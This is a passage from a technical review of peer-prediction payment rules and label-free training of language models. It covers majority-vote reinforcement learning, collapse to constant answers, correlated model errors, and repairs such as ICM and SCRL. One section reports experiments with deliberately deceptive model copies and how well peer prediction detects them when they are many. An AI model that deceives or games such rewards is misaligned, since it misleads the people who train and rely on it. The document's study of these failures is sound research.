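| Both honest | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| Both swap A and B | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| One honest, one says A for half of the Bs | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Both always say A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both report odd or even file numbers | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.063 |

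Reporting the file number scores higher than reporting honestly under every rule. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies only to reports a rater derives from the intended signal, because the file number is a different signal.

Gao and colleagues prove two results about scoring rules that use only the reports and not the distribution of the signals. For every such rule, there is a situation with several signals in which reporting the intended one honestly is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If observing the intended signal also takes effort, there is a situation in which some other equilibrium is better for everyone. The second result holds because an effortless signal can have the same distribution as the intended one. Reporting either signal then earns the same payment, but only the honest raters put in the effort.

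They propose checking some reports against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant's grade. They found that paying a flat fee for the unchecked reports works better than scoring them with a peer-prediction rule. Suppose a careful look at a picture costs the rater 0.05, and a check uses the subtraction rule to compare the rater's report with a trusted report that is as reliable as an honest rater's. An honest report then earns 0.22 when checked, and one based on the file number earns 0.

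- With a flat fee, a check must make the effort worthwhile. That takes a checking probability of $0.05/0.22$, or about 23%.
- With the subtraction rule for unchecked reports, honest raters earn $0.22-0.05=0.17$ overall, while those who use file numbers earn $0.5(1-c)$, where $c$ is the checking probability. Honesty pays better only if $c$ is at least 66%.

The peer payment requires more checks because it rewards the coordination that the checks have to overcome. Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee needs no more checks than any existing peer-prediction rule that doesn't require knowledge of the signal distribution.

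Dasgupta and Ghosh had reached a more hopeful result about trusted raters. In their model, even a small chance that a reliable rater is working on each task makes careful, honest rating essentially the only equilibrium. But their raters share no signal that takes little effort to observe, so careless raters earn nothing from each other and a slight incentive is enough to change their behavior.

### Two replies

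Shnayder and colleagues discuss the same problem, with the colour of an image's top-left pixel as one example. They show that nobody gains from reporting the easy signal under correlated agreement if the intended signal, reported honestly, earns more than any other signal could. An organiser can use this condition to check whether the rule is safe, but the rule doesn't ensure that the condition holds. The clear pictures don't meet it, because the intended signal earns 0.22 and the easy one earns 0.50.

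Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accept the objection and add an assumption to get around it. In their example, graders can judge an essay by its quality, its writing or its length. The quality and the writing are each equally likely to be good or bad, and the essay is equally likely to be long or short. Graders perceive quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time and length always. Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula would pay 0.08 for judging quality, 0.32 for judging the writing and 0.50 for measuring the length, which is the reverse of what a teacher wants.

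The mechanism relies on the assumption that people who know more can also predict what people who know less will say. When asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida, and those who know it is Maine also know that most people guess Florida. Raters can therefore report their own judgement together with the answers they expect from less careful raters, and the mechanism gives a higher reward for the deeper information. It must be given either a ranking of the kinds of judgement or enough questions to learn one. This replaces an answer key with knowledge about expertise, which may be easier to obtain but still comes from outside the reports.

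### Raters who learn from their payments

A good equilibrium helps only if raters reach it. Under output agreement, even a mostly honest population could drift toward a constant answer. With the subtraction, if a share $a$ of raters always answers A, honest raters score $0.22(1-a)$ and the others score 0, so honesty spreads from any starting share of honest raters above zero.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, proved a stronger result for two raters who adjust their behaviour over a long series of yes-or-no questions. In each round, a rater chooses to report the signal, reverse it, or ignore it and say either 1 or 0. The rater is paid 1 for matching the partner's current report and loses 1 for matching the partner's previous one.

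Feng and colleagues first show that having "no regret" is not enough to make learners' reports informative. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed strategy would have earned noticeably more per round. Two such learners can still follow a sequence of reports that they fixed in advance and that is unrelated to their signals. They therefore consider learners whose choices depend only on how much each of the four strategies would have earned so far. This family includes several standard algorithms and the replicator dynamics from earlier. With probability 1, two learners of this kind either both end up honest or both end up reversing their signals.

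Constant answers fall behind other strategies because their rewards cancel over time. A rater who always says 1 gains when the partner says 1 and loses the same amount in the next round, so the running total stays between −1 and 1. Answering honestly and reversing every answer always have equal and opposite totals. Once both raters favor the same one of these two strategies, each rater's choices increase the other's total for it.

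Every algorithm tested, including one outside the family, converged in simulations of 800 rounds, repeated 400 times for each algorithm. The probabilities the paper gives for the simulated signals add up to 1.2, presumably because of a misprint. The proof also requires each kind of agreement to be more likely than each kind of disagreement, which is true of the clear pictures but not the blurred ones. It is an open problem whether any rule achieves the same with more than two answers.

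The learners' four options also exclude reporting the file number, a signal that takes little effort to obtain. Suppose a share $a$ of a population reports file numbers and the rest report honestly. Raters score nothing when paired with someone from the other group, so honest raters average $0.22(1-a)$ and file-number reporters average $0.5a$. When $a$ exceeds about 31%, reporting file numbers scores higher than honesty and takes over the population.

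### Samples from one model

To apply the subtraction rule to a language model, let two sampled responses play the two raters. Over a large set of questions, their expected payment is

$$\mathbb E_x\sum_a p(a\mid x)^2-\sum_a\bar p(a)^2,$$

where $\bar p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ across all questions. The first term is agreement on the same question and the second is agreement on different ones. The next table uses yes-or-no questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes".

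| Policy | With subtraction | Mutual information of two samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.50 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0% |
| "Yes" if the question has an even number of words | 0.50 | 0.69 | about 50% |
| Right in 70% of responses to each question | 0.08 | 0.01 | 70% |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The constant answer now gets zero reward instead of the highest possible reward, so a model that maximises this reward can't collapse to a constant answer. But the policy that counts words gets the same reward as the one that is always right. The text of the question is an easy signal for a language model to use, because every sample receives all of it without noise. Any other even split of the questions gets the same reward too, as with Ding's marginal-entropy bonus.

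These rules also don't stop a model from settling on a wrong answer. The model that is right in 70% of its responses can raise its score from 0.08 to 0.50 by always giving its preferred answer, and the gain is the same on questions where that answer is wrong. The determinant rule doesn't prevent this either. Kong shows that it can rank three or more informative raters by quality without an answer key, but only if their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, and samples from one model tend to share their mistakes.

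On questions with free-form answers, subtracting an answer's share of the whole batch from its share of the responses to one question has little effect at first. If the correct answers are nearly all different, answers to different questions rarely match, and the rule is almost the same as plain agreement. The subtraction matters more when one answer becomes common across questions. Suppose the answer 1 makes up 60% of all responses in a batch, and on one question five of eight responses say 1 while three say 7, which is rare elsewhere. The rule scores 1 at 0.025 and 7 at about 0.375, so the update favours 7 even if 1 is correct.

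Under GRPO, this penalty has to be applied early, because a group whose answers all agree produces no update even with the penalty. It can keep a constant answer from spreading while the groups are still divided, but it can't undo a complete collapse.

Spot checks work differently on a model than on people. A student who might be checked on any essay has a reason to read all of them carefully. When a model is trained with Gao and colleagues' scheme, every response to an unchecked question gets the same reward and so produces no update, which leaves only gold-reward training on the checked questions. The model improves on the unchecked questions only as far as what it learns from the checked ones carries over.

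## Peer prediction used to train and judge language models

The payment rules described so far need the probabilities of pairs of reports, which an organiser has to know in advance or estimate by counting. Counting fails when every answer is a different paragraph of text. A language model can supply these probabilities because it can compute the probability of any text, either alone or following another text.

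Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this to score models whose answers nobody can check. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert although it may be tiny, predicts one participant's answer twice: once from the question alone, and once after reading another participant's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer the expert reads and $A_t$ the one it predicts, the author of $A_s$ earns

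$$\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability of $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is $\ln2.5\approx0.92$. If the probability instead falls to 0.1, the score is −0.69. Participants take turns in both roles, and each participant's total score is the sum over all pairings and experts. When the expert's probabilities are accurate, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers, so a constant answer scores zero on average.

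### Two guarantees for honest answers

The first theorem assumes that each participant has a private answer, and that all participants and experts know the joint distribution of these answers (the shared-prior assumption). A logarithmic scoring rule gives the expert an incentive to report its true probabilities. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof of the second claim applies the data processing inequality twice, first to the answer the expert reads and then to the one it predicts.

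As under the earlier rules, swapping labels can receive the same reward as honest reporting. "Honest" means only that a participant reports its own answer, which may be wrong.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and experts draw their beliefs independently from one population, within two limits. $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, and $L_0$ limits how far two members' probabilities for the same answer can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose nobody should be able to gain more than $\epsilon$ by abandoning honesty, and let $R=(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$. With probability $1-\delta$, this holds if the numbers of experts and of participants are each at least

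$$16R\,\log\big(R+|\mathcal A|/\delta\big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers.

With $I_0=L_0=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires about 1,470 experts and as many participants for four options, and about 1.6 million of each for free text of about 1,000 characters. (A remark in the proof has $\epsilon^2$ where the theorem has $\epsilon$, which would raise both figures.) The main training experiment used one expert and four participants. The theorem guarantees nothing for groups of that size, though it is a reason to expect larger groups to help.

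### Tests on honest and deceptive models

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller. The questions came from a pool of 37,079 in 85 subject areas.

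This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than training on grades from a 7B judge did. It had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to restore what a model already knows without adding to it. Because three of the four copies were honest, simply favoring the majority might also have worked in this experiment.

When used to evaluate models with a 7B expert, the method generally scored Llama's 405B version above the 70B and the 70B above the 8B. Across subjects, average scores had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

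Smaller experts were often better at separating honest participants from deceptive ones. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert is hurt more by a misleading answer because it depends on what it reads, whereas a strong expert can work out the answer alone. The pattern also held in groups drawn from several model families and in those with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, so similarity to an honest majority can't fully explain it.

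But the results varied across head-to-head tests. The best result came from an expert larger than the participants. Qwen2.5-7B scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B above the deceptive one on 80.6% of questions. When Qwen2.5-3B scored two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on only 44.3% of questions.

Correctness is harder to predict than honesty. The table gives the correlation between the score of an answer and whether it was right.

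| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading by a judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why the correlation is negative with the 7B expert, where answers with higher scores were more likely to be wrong. They recommend choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, so the method again needs a small answer key.

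The method can also fail when deception is common. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7B expert, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360M expert, honest copies still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The theorem assumes that the expert knows how each participant turns its personal answer into a report, but in the experiments the expert was given only three earlier questions with the participants' answers, too few to learn that a participant is systematically lying.

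### Several models answering in turn

Xu and colleagues had already used mutual information to evaluate models' judgments in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2025). Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, turn a similar score into a training weight. Three small models answer a question in random order, each reading the answers before its own. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the group's answer. Each earlier model $i$ then computes how much its own answer $y_i$ raises its probability of writing $y_N$:

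$$r_i=\log p_i(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\log p_i(y_N\mid x).$$

The model next trains on $y_i$, which makes that answer more likely, with weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_i/\tau}},\qquad \tau=3.$$

The weight is 0.12 when $r_i=6$, 0.50 when $r_i=0$ and 0.88 when $r_i=-6$. The last model trains on $y_N$ at full weight, and the order changes with every pass over the data.

The stated purpose is to correct models most strongly when they disagree with the group, but the update as written reinforces each model's own answer, and does so most strongly when that answer points away from the group's. The weight also doesn't discourage constant answers, because an answer that reveals nothing about $y_N$ gets a weight of 0.5, more than an informative one.

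Accuracy still rose. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B after five passes over the test questions without the answers.

| Test | Peer-predictive training | Imitating one majority response per question |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| MATH-500, integer answers only | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 4.3 | 1.2 |

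Some of the individual gains are within the noise. For example, Gemma's accuracy on the word problems rose from 56.6% to 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs. The majority-vote column comes from supervised imitation, so it doesn't show how the method compares with the reinforcement learning of Zuo and colleagues. None of the reported comparisons has the models answer in turn while giving every update the same weight, so the gains may come from reading other models' answers and have little to do with the peer-prediction score.

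Feng, Zhang and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls and eventually converges, but they build this into their equations by assuming that the group's signal begins above every model and can only get stronger. If any model starts with some accuracy, all of them reach 100% under the equations, whereas the gains in the experiments levelled off within five passes.

### Labels that predict one another

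In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) apply mutual prediction to the labels of a dataset. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for true-or-false labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from each other. It maximises

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled claims})-\mathcal I,$$

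where $\mathcal I$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The search starts from eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, keeps every change that raises $U$, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

Unlike the peer-prediction scores, the sum subtracts nothing for labels that would be predictable anyway, so labelling everything "true" brings it close to its maximum of zero. A constant report likewise scores highest under output agreement. ICM relies on the contradiction count to exclude this solution. For preference data, the list contains each comparison in both orders, and "A is better than B" must get the opposite label to "B is better than A", so using one label for everything produces a contradiction on every pair. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, the search almost always ended with one label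 for everything on Alpaca, a set of preference comparisons. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The rule excludes little else. It allows labels that always favour the longer response, and labels that get every comparison backwards. Only the pretrained model's existing concept of "better" favours the intended labels. Wen and colleagues illustrated this with a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance on it.

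ICM did well when the model had the right concept. Models fine-tuned on its labels scored 77.0% on judging GSM8K solutions and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models fine-tuned on correct labels. On Alpaca they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models fine-tuned on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

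### Attempts to repeat and break ICM

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with methods that need much less computation in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Much of the benefit on these datasets may therefore come from showing the model the task's format.

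They could not reproduce ICM's results, even though they ran the official code with settings its creators confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without known answers, nobody could have told when to stop the search. They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaks information about the correct labels. It forces two responses to have the same label exactly when their correct labels are the same, so one obvious response can determine the labels of the others.

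The researchers' less resource-intensive methods could also collapse. When they trained on larger datasets and generated new labels between updates, accuracy mostly stopped improving or fell to between 50% and 55% within two passes. Generating the labels only once prevented the collapse, but the larger datasets then brought no improvement.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added distractions to the data. In one test, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were true, and nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning. This is again the problem of labels agreeing on an easy signal instead of the truth. The tests used a substitute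 for ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about ICM.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) report a more favourable result in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, where they used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups. As examples in the prompt, ICM's labels worked about as well as real survey answers, with 71.7% against 71.2% accuracy on questions about national opinion. Equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors scored about eight points lower. A coherent set of labels gives the model a pattern to continue, even if parts of it are wrong. But the method brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions for Brazil worse. With a weaker base model, OLMo-3-7B, it did worse than using no examples on three of four datasets.

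These failures fit the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a set of answers, and proves a bound on accuracy when training combines coherence with some known labels. The bound is tightest when the pretrained model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the true answers. The bound guarantees nothing when there are no known labels, and the paper offers only a conjecture for that case.

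### How often models share their mistakes

Using several models instead of one helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | If they chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
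| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that includes the models' probabilities. Models can easily agree more often than they would by choosing at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of these every model chose the same option, but on others the answers were spread out.

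Pairing models from different families is a common precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it achieves little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With $p_1=p_2=0.25$, lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both models err from 13.0% to 11.1%, still well above the 6.3% for independent errors. The measured rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to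 8.9%.

Adding more models has the same limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provides only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair among $n$ judges has correlation $\rho$, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. For nine judges, this number is two when $\rho$ is about 0.44.

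### What shared mistakes do to the guarantees

The honesty theorems still hold when models share mistakes, but the scores then reward those mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes", and the models are as likely to answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes" as the reverse.

| First model | Second model | How often they agree | Mutual information |
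|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right | 80% right, independent errors | 68% | 0.07 |
| 80% right | 80% right, same errors | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always right | 80% right | 80% | 0.19 |

Two models can raise their score tenfold by making the same mistakes, with no change in accuracy. If one model then corrects its mistakes alone, its score falls from 0.69 to 0.19. Under the subtraction rule, the score similarly rises from 0.18 to 0.50 when the models share mistakes, then falls to 0.30 for a model that corrects its own. In free text, a well-informed model might avoid this loss by describing the error that others are likely to make, but a short final answer can't include such a description.

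Kim and colleagues observed a similar penalty when they used one model as a judge and graded others against its answers. The grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

The second theorem requires many experts, which averages out individual quirks but not a belief they all hold. It also assumes that the experts are drawn independently, and models trained on much the same text are far from independent. In peer-predictive self-training, a shared mistake can pass from answer to answer until it becomes the group's answer, and the assumption that the group signal is better than every member's then fails. ICM has no independent source, since a single pretrained model is used to score how well every label fits the others.

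Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues count such cases to get a lower bound on shared errors. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and the count alone showed that at least 11% were. The count misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because neither model contradicts itself.

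## Repairs that use only the model's own answers

A developer with one model and no answer key can still change how training uses the votes. When judging any such repair, it helps to ask whether a model would still earn the maximum reward if it gave the same answer to every question, and whether it would if it always gave the same wrong answer to one question.

The answer to the second question is yes for every repair in this section, so the first question separates them better. The answer is always yes because a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A repair can influence which answer wins while the model's answers still disagree, as the intervention by Lin and colleagues did, but it can't penalize a wrong answer once they all agree on it. That requires outside information, such as the result from a proof checker.

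### Stopping early, storing the labels or choosing easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for the collapse of their DAPO run. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so any of them would have worked for choosing when to stop. Early stopping doesn't change the reward, but it ends the run before the model settles on a constant answer.

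They also stored the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer to each question and used it as the pseudo-label for the whole run. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with labels from the changing model. This repair does stop a constant answer from being optimal, because a model that always answers 1 is now rewarded only on questions whose stored label is 1. If those are 2.4% of the questions, its average reward is 0.024 instead of 1.

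A wrong stored label stays wrong, so training penalizes a model that finds the correct answer. On the training questions, the policy with the highest reward is exactly as accurate as the first vote. Stored labels don't guarantee good results on other questions either. He and colleagues used fixed votes and reused old responses in one run, and it still collapsed.

The third remedy was to train on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 questions. Shafayat and colleagues chose one set by how often the untrained model was right, which requires labels, and another without labels, by how many votes the model's majority answer received. Neither set led to a collapse in three passes, and accuracy came close to that of gold-reward training on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base was also stable on these questions, although they had been chosen using the smaller model's answers.

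In the run on questions chosen by accuracy, the majority-vote reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.9. Most groups of answers were therefore nearly unanimous and gave the model little to learn from, which Shafayat and colleagues think is why it didn't learn to exploit the reward. This also fits Ding's theory, in which questions with a clear favourite answer resist a shared push. But a model that gave the same answer to every question would still earn the maximum reward, and Shafayat and colleagues say that longer training could still end in collapse. They call the approach curriculum learning, but training never moved on to the harder questions, where votes are least reliable.

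### Withholding the label when the vote is split

Under GRPO, each response in a majority of 20% gets an advantage of 2, while one in a majority of 80% gets only 0.5. Weak majorities are also the ones most likely to be wrong. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore propose selective-complementary training (SCRL), which gives positive labels more cautiously and adds negative ones:

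1. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points.
2. An answer gets a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the responses that reached it have at least average token entropy.
3. Each response gets the reward

$$r_i=p(a_i)\,\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]+\big(p(a_i)-0.125\big)\,\mathbf 1[a_i\in\mathcal N]-0.1\,\big(\bar H(a_i)-\bar H\big).$$

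Here $p(a_i)$ is the share of votes for answer $a_i$, $\hat a$ is the pseudo-label if there is one, and $\mathcal N$ is the set of answers with negative labels. $\bar H(a_i)$ is the average token entropy of the responses with that answer, and $\bar H$ is the average over all responses. If the leading answer has 11 of 32 votes, or 34%, no response gets a positive label. An answer with one vote and unusually uncertain reasoning gets about −0.09 from the second term.

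The last term applies to every response, even on a question with no labels. On such a question, it is the only source of differences between rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Withholding the labels therefore still leaves an update that rewards certainty.

The entropy term cancels out when averaged over a group. The rest of the reward averages at most 1, and reaches 1 only when the group is unanimous. A model that always gives the same answer passes both thresholds on every question and still earns the maximum.

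The table gives average accuracy in percent under plain majority voting and under SCRL, with 32 votes per question. Minerva is a set of problems that require physics knowledge.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.6 → 8.4 | 16.8 → 26.9 |
| AMC | 39.4 → 41.5 | 65.7 → 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | 66.9 → 68.2 | 85.7 → 85.6 |
| Minerva | 31.6 → 29.5 | 14.5 → 41.6 |
| GPQA | 25.0 → 25.7 | 25.5 → 25.4 |

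Most of the benefit is on AIME 2025 and on Minerva with the 7B model, where plain voting peaked at 14.5% before breaking down during training. The smaller model's gain on AIME 2025 is fewer than two problems out of 30.

The same model did worse on Minerva with SCRL. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of physics and to correct answers having several equivalent forms, so the vote rarely passes the thresholds. Caution about positive labels is not enough by itself. When they removed the negative labels, the 3B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 1.2%, below that of plain voting.

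### Rewarding the whole distribution of answers

Majority voting gives every losing answer the same reward, whether it narrowly lost or got a single vote. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, score each answer separately. Their method, DARE, uses the number of votes $n(a)$ and the average token entropy $u(a)$ of the responses behind them:

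$$\hat p(a)=\frac{n(a)/u(a)}{\sum_b n(b)/u(b)},\qquad r(a)=\hat p(a)+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{n(a)}{M}\Big)\big(1-u(a)\big).$$

$M$ is the number of responses, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a bonus for rare answers that the model reached with confidence. DARE also drops answers with very low $\hat p(a)$ and recalculates the rest.

In the earlier group of eight, the answer 12 got five votes, 15 got two and 9 got one. If their entropies are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively and $\alpha$ is 0.5, their rewards before any answers are dropped are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.30, so 15 now gets a higher reward than the majority answer. This helps if 15 is correct, but a wrong answer that the model reached with equal confidence would get the same bonus.

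If every response has the same entropy $u$ and answer $a$ has share $q_a$ of the votes, the average reward in the group is

$$1-\big[1-\alpha(1-u)\big]\Big(1-\sum_a q_a^2\Big).$$

This is highest when the group is unanimous, whatever the answer. If the entropies are very unequal and $\alpha$ is large, a group with a few dissenters can earn slightly more than a unanimous one, regardless of who is right. So a constant answer is still optimal, or very nearly so.

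Du and colleagues compared DARE with plain voting on MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC and GPQA. Average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 46.6% to 48.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. (These averages come from the individual scores. The paper's own averages are all about two points higher, so the gains are the same.)

Using the distribution instead of the majority accounts for only a small part of the improvement. For the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, plain voting scored 15.8% and the distribution reward alone scored 16.6%. Adding the bonus and removing rare answers raised the score to 19.8%. The paper's analysis of training speed counts the steps needed to reach each level of accuracy, so it can't show whether accuracy later falls.

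### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, let the majority decide which responses to favour, then give more to those that reason differently from the rest. Their method, EVOL-RL, uses a separate embedding model, which converts each response's reasoning into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two responses are. The novelty of response $i$ is

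$$u_i=1-\tfrac12(\bar s_i+m_i),$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the other responses on its side of the vote and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest response on either side. EVOL-RL rescales novelty within each side to a value $\tilde u_i$ between 0 and 1 and then sets the reward:

- A majority response gets $0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i$.
- A minority response gets $-1+0.5\,\tilde u_i$.
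- A response without a readable numerical answer gets $-1$.

Every majority response therefore gets a higher reward than any minority response. The method also adds a bonus for token entropy and loosens the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability.

Even in a unanimous group, some responses now get higher rewards than others, so training continues. But these rewards encourage the model to vary its reasoning without encouraging it to vary its answers. A model that writes varied text and always answers 1 stays in the upper band on every question. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues did much the same, and EVOL-RL would probably rate its nearly random text as highly novel. Ding's marginal-entropy bonus works against a constant answer because it rewards variety in the answers across questions.

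The next table is for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on MATH-500. Each cell gives average accuracy and then pass@16, in percent.

| Test | Before training | Plain voting | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 19.0 / 43.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

Plain voting reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts, and EVOL-RL increased it. Zhou and colleagues also found that, among questions with a wrong majority answer, the share with at least one correct response fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps under plain voting but stayed at about 50% under EVOL-RL. If the model keeps producing some correct answers, they could later become the majority. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, and EVOL-RL still rewards those answers less than the wrong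 majority answer.

The entropy bonus can matter more than the novelty reward. When the model trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 17.1% with the full method, 15.9% without the novelty reward and 6.6% without the entropy bonus. The same three additions also improved gold-reward training, by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better exploration in general rather than from correcting the faults of majority voting.

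### Agreement across wordings and reasoning steps

If a mistake depends on how someone phrased the question, rewording the question may expose it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, have the model answer a question, rewrite it and answer the new version. If answer $a$ has share $p_0(a)$ of the votes under the original wording and $p_1(a)$ under the new one, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean $h(a)$ of the two shares:

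$$h(a)=\frac{2}{1/p_0(a)+1/p_1(a)}.$$

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, and it counts as zero if either share is zero. In the following example, adding the two shares would select a wrong answer, while the harmonic mean selects the right one.

| Answer | Original wording | New wording | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 15 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
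| 9 (wrong) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the correct answer is equally likely under both wordings, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. But a wrong answer that comes from a misconception about the subject can easily survive rewording. Their theorem also requires $p_0(a)+p_1(a)$ to be below 1 for every answer, so it excludes cases where any answer averages half the votes or more. They say majority voting can solve these cases, but a clear majority can be wrong, and the excluded cases include collapsed models.

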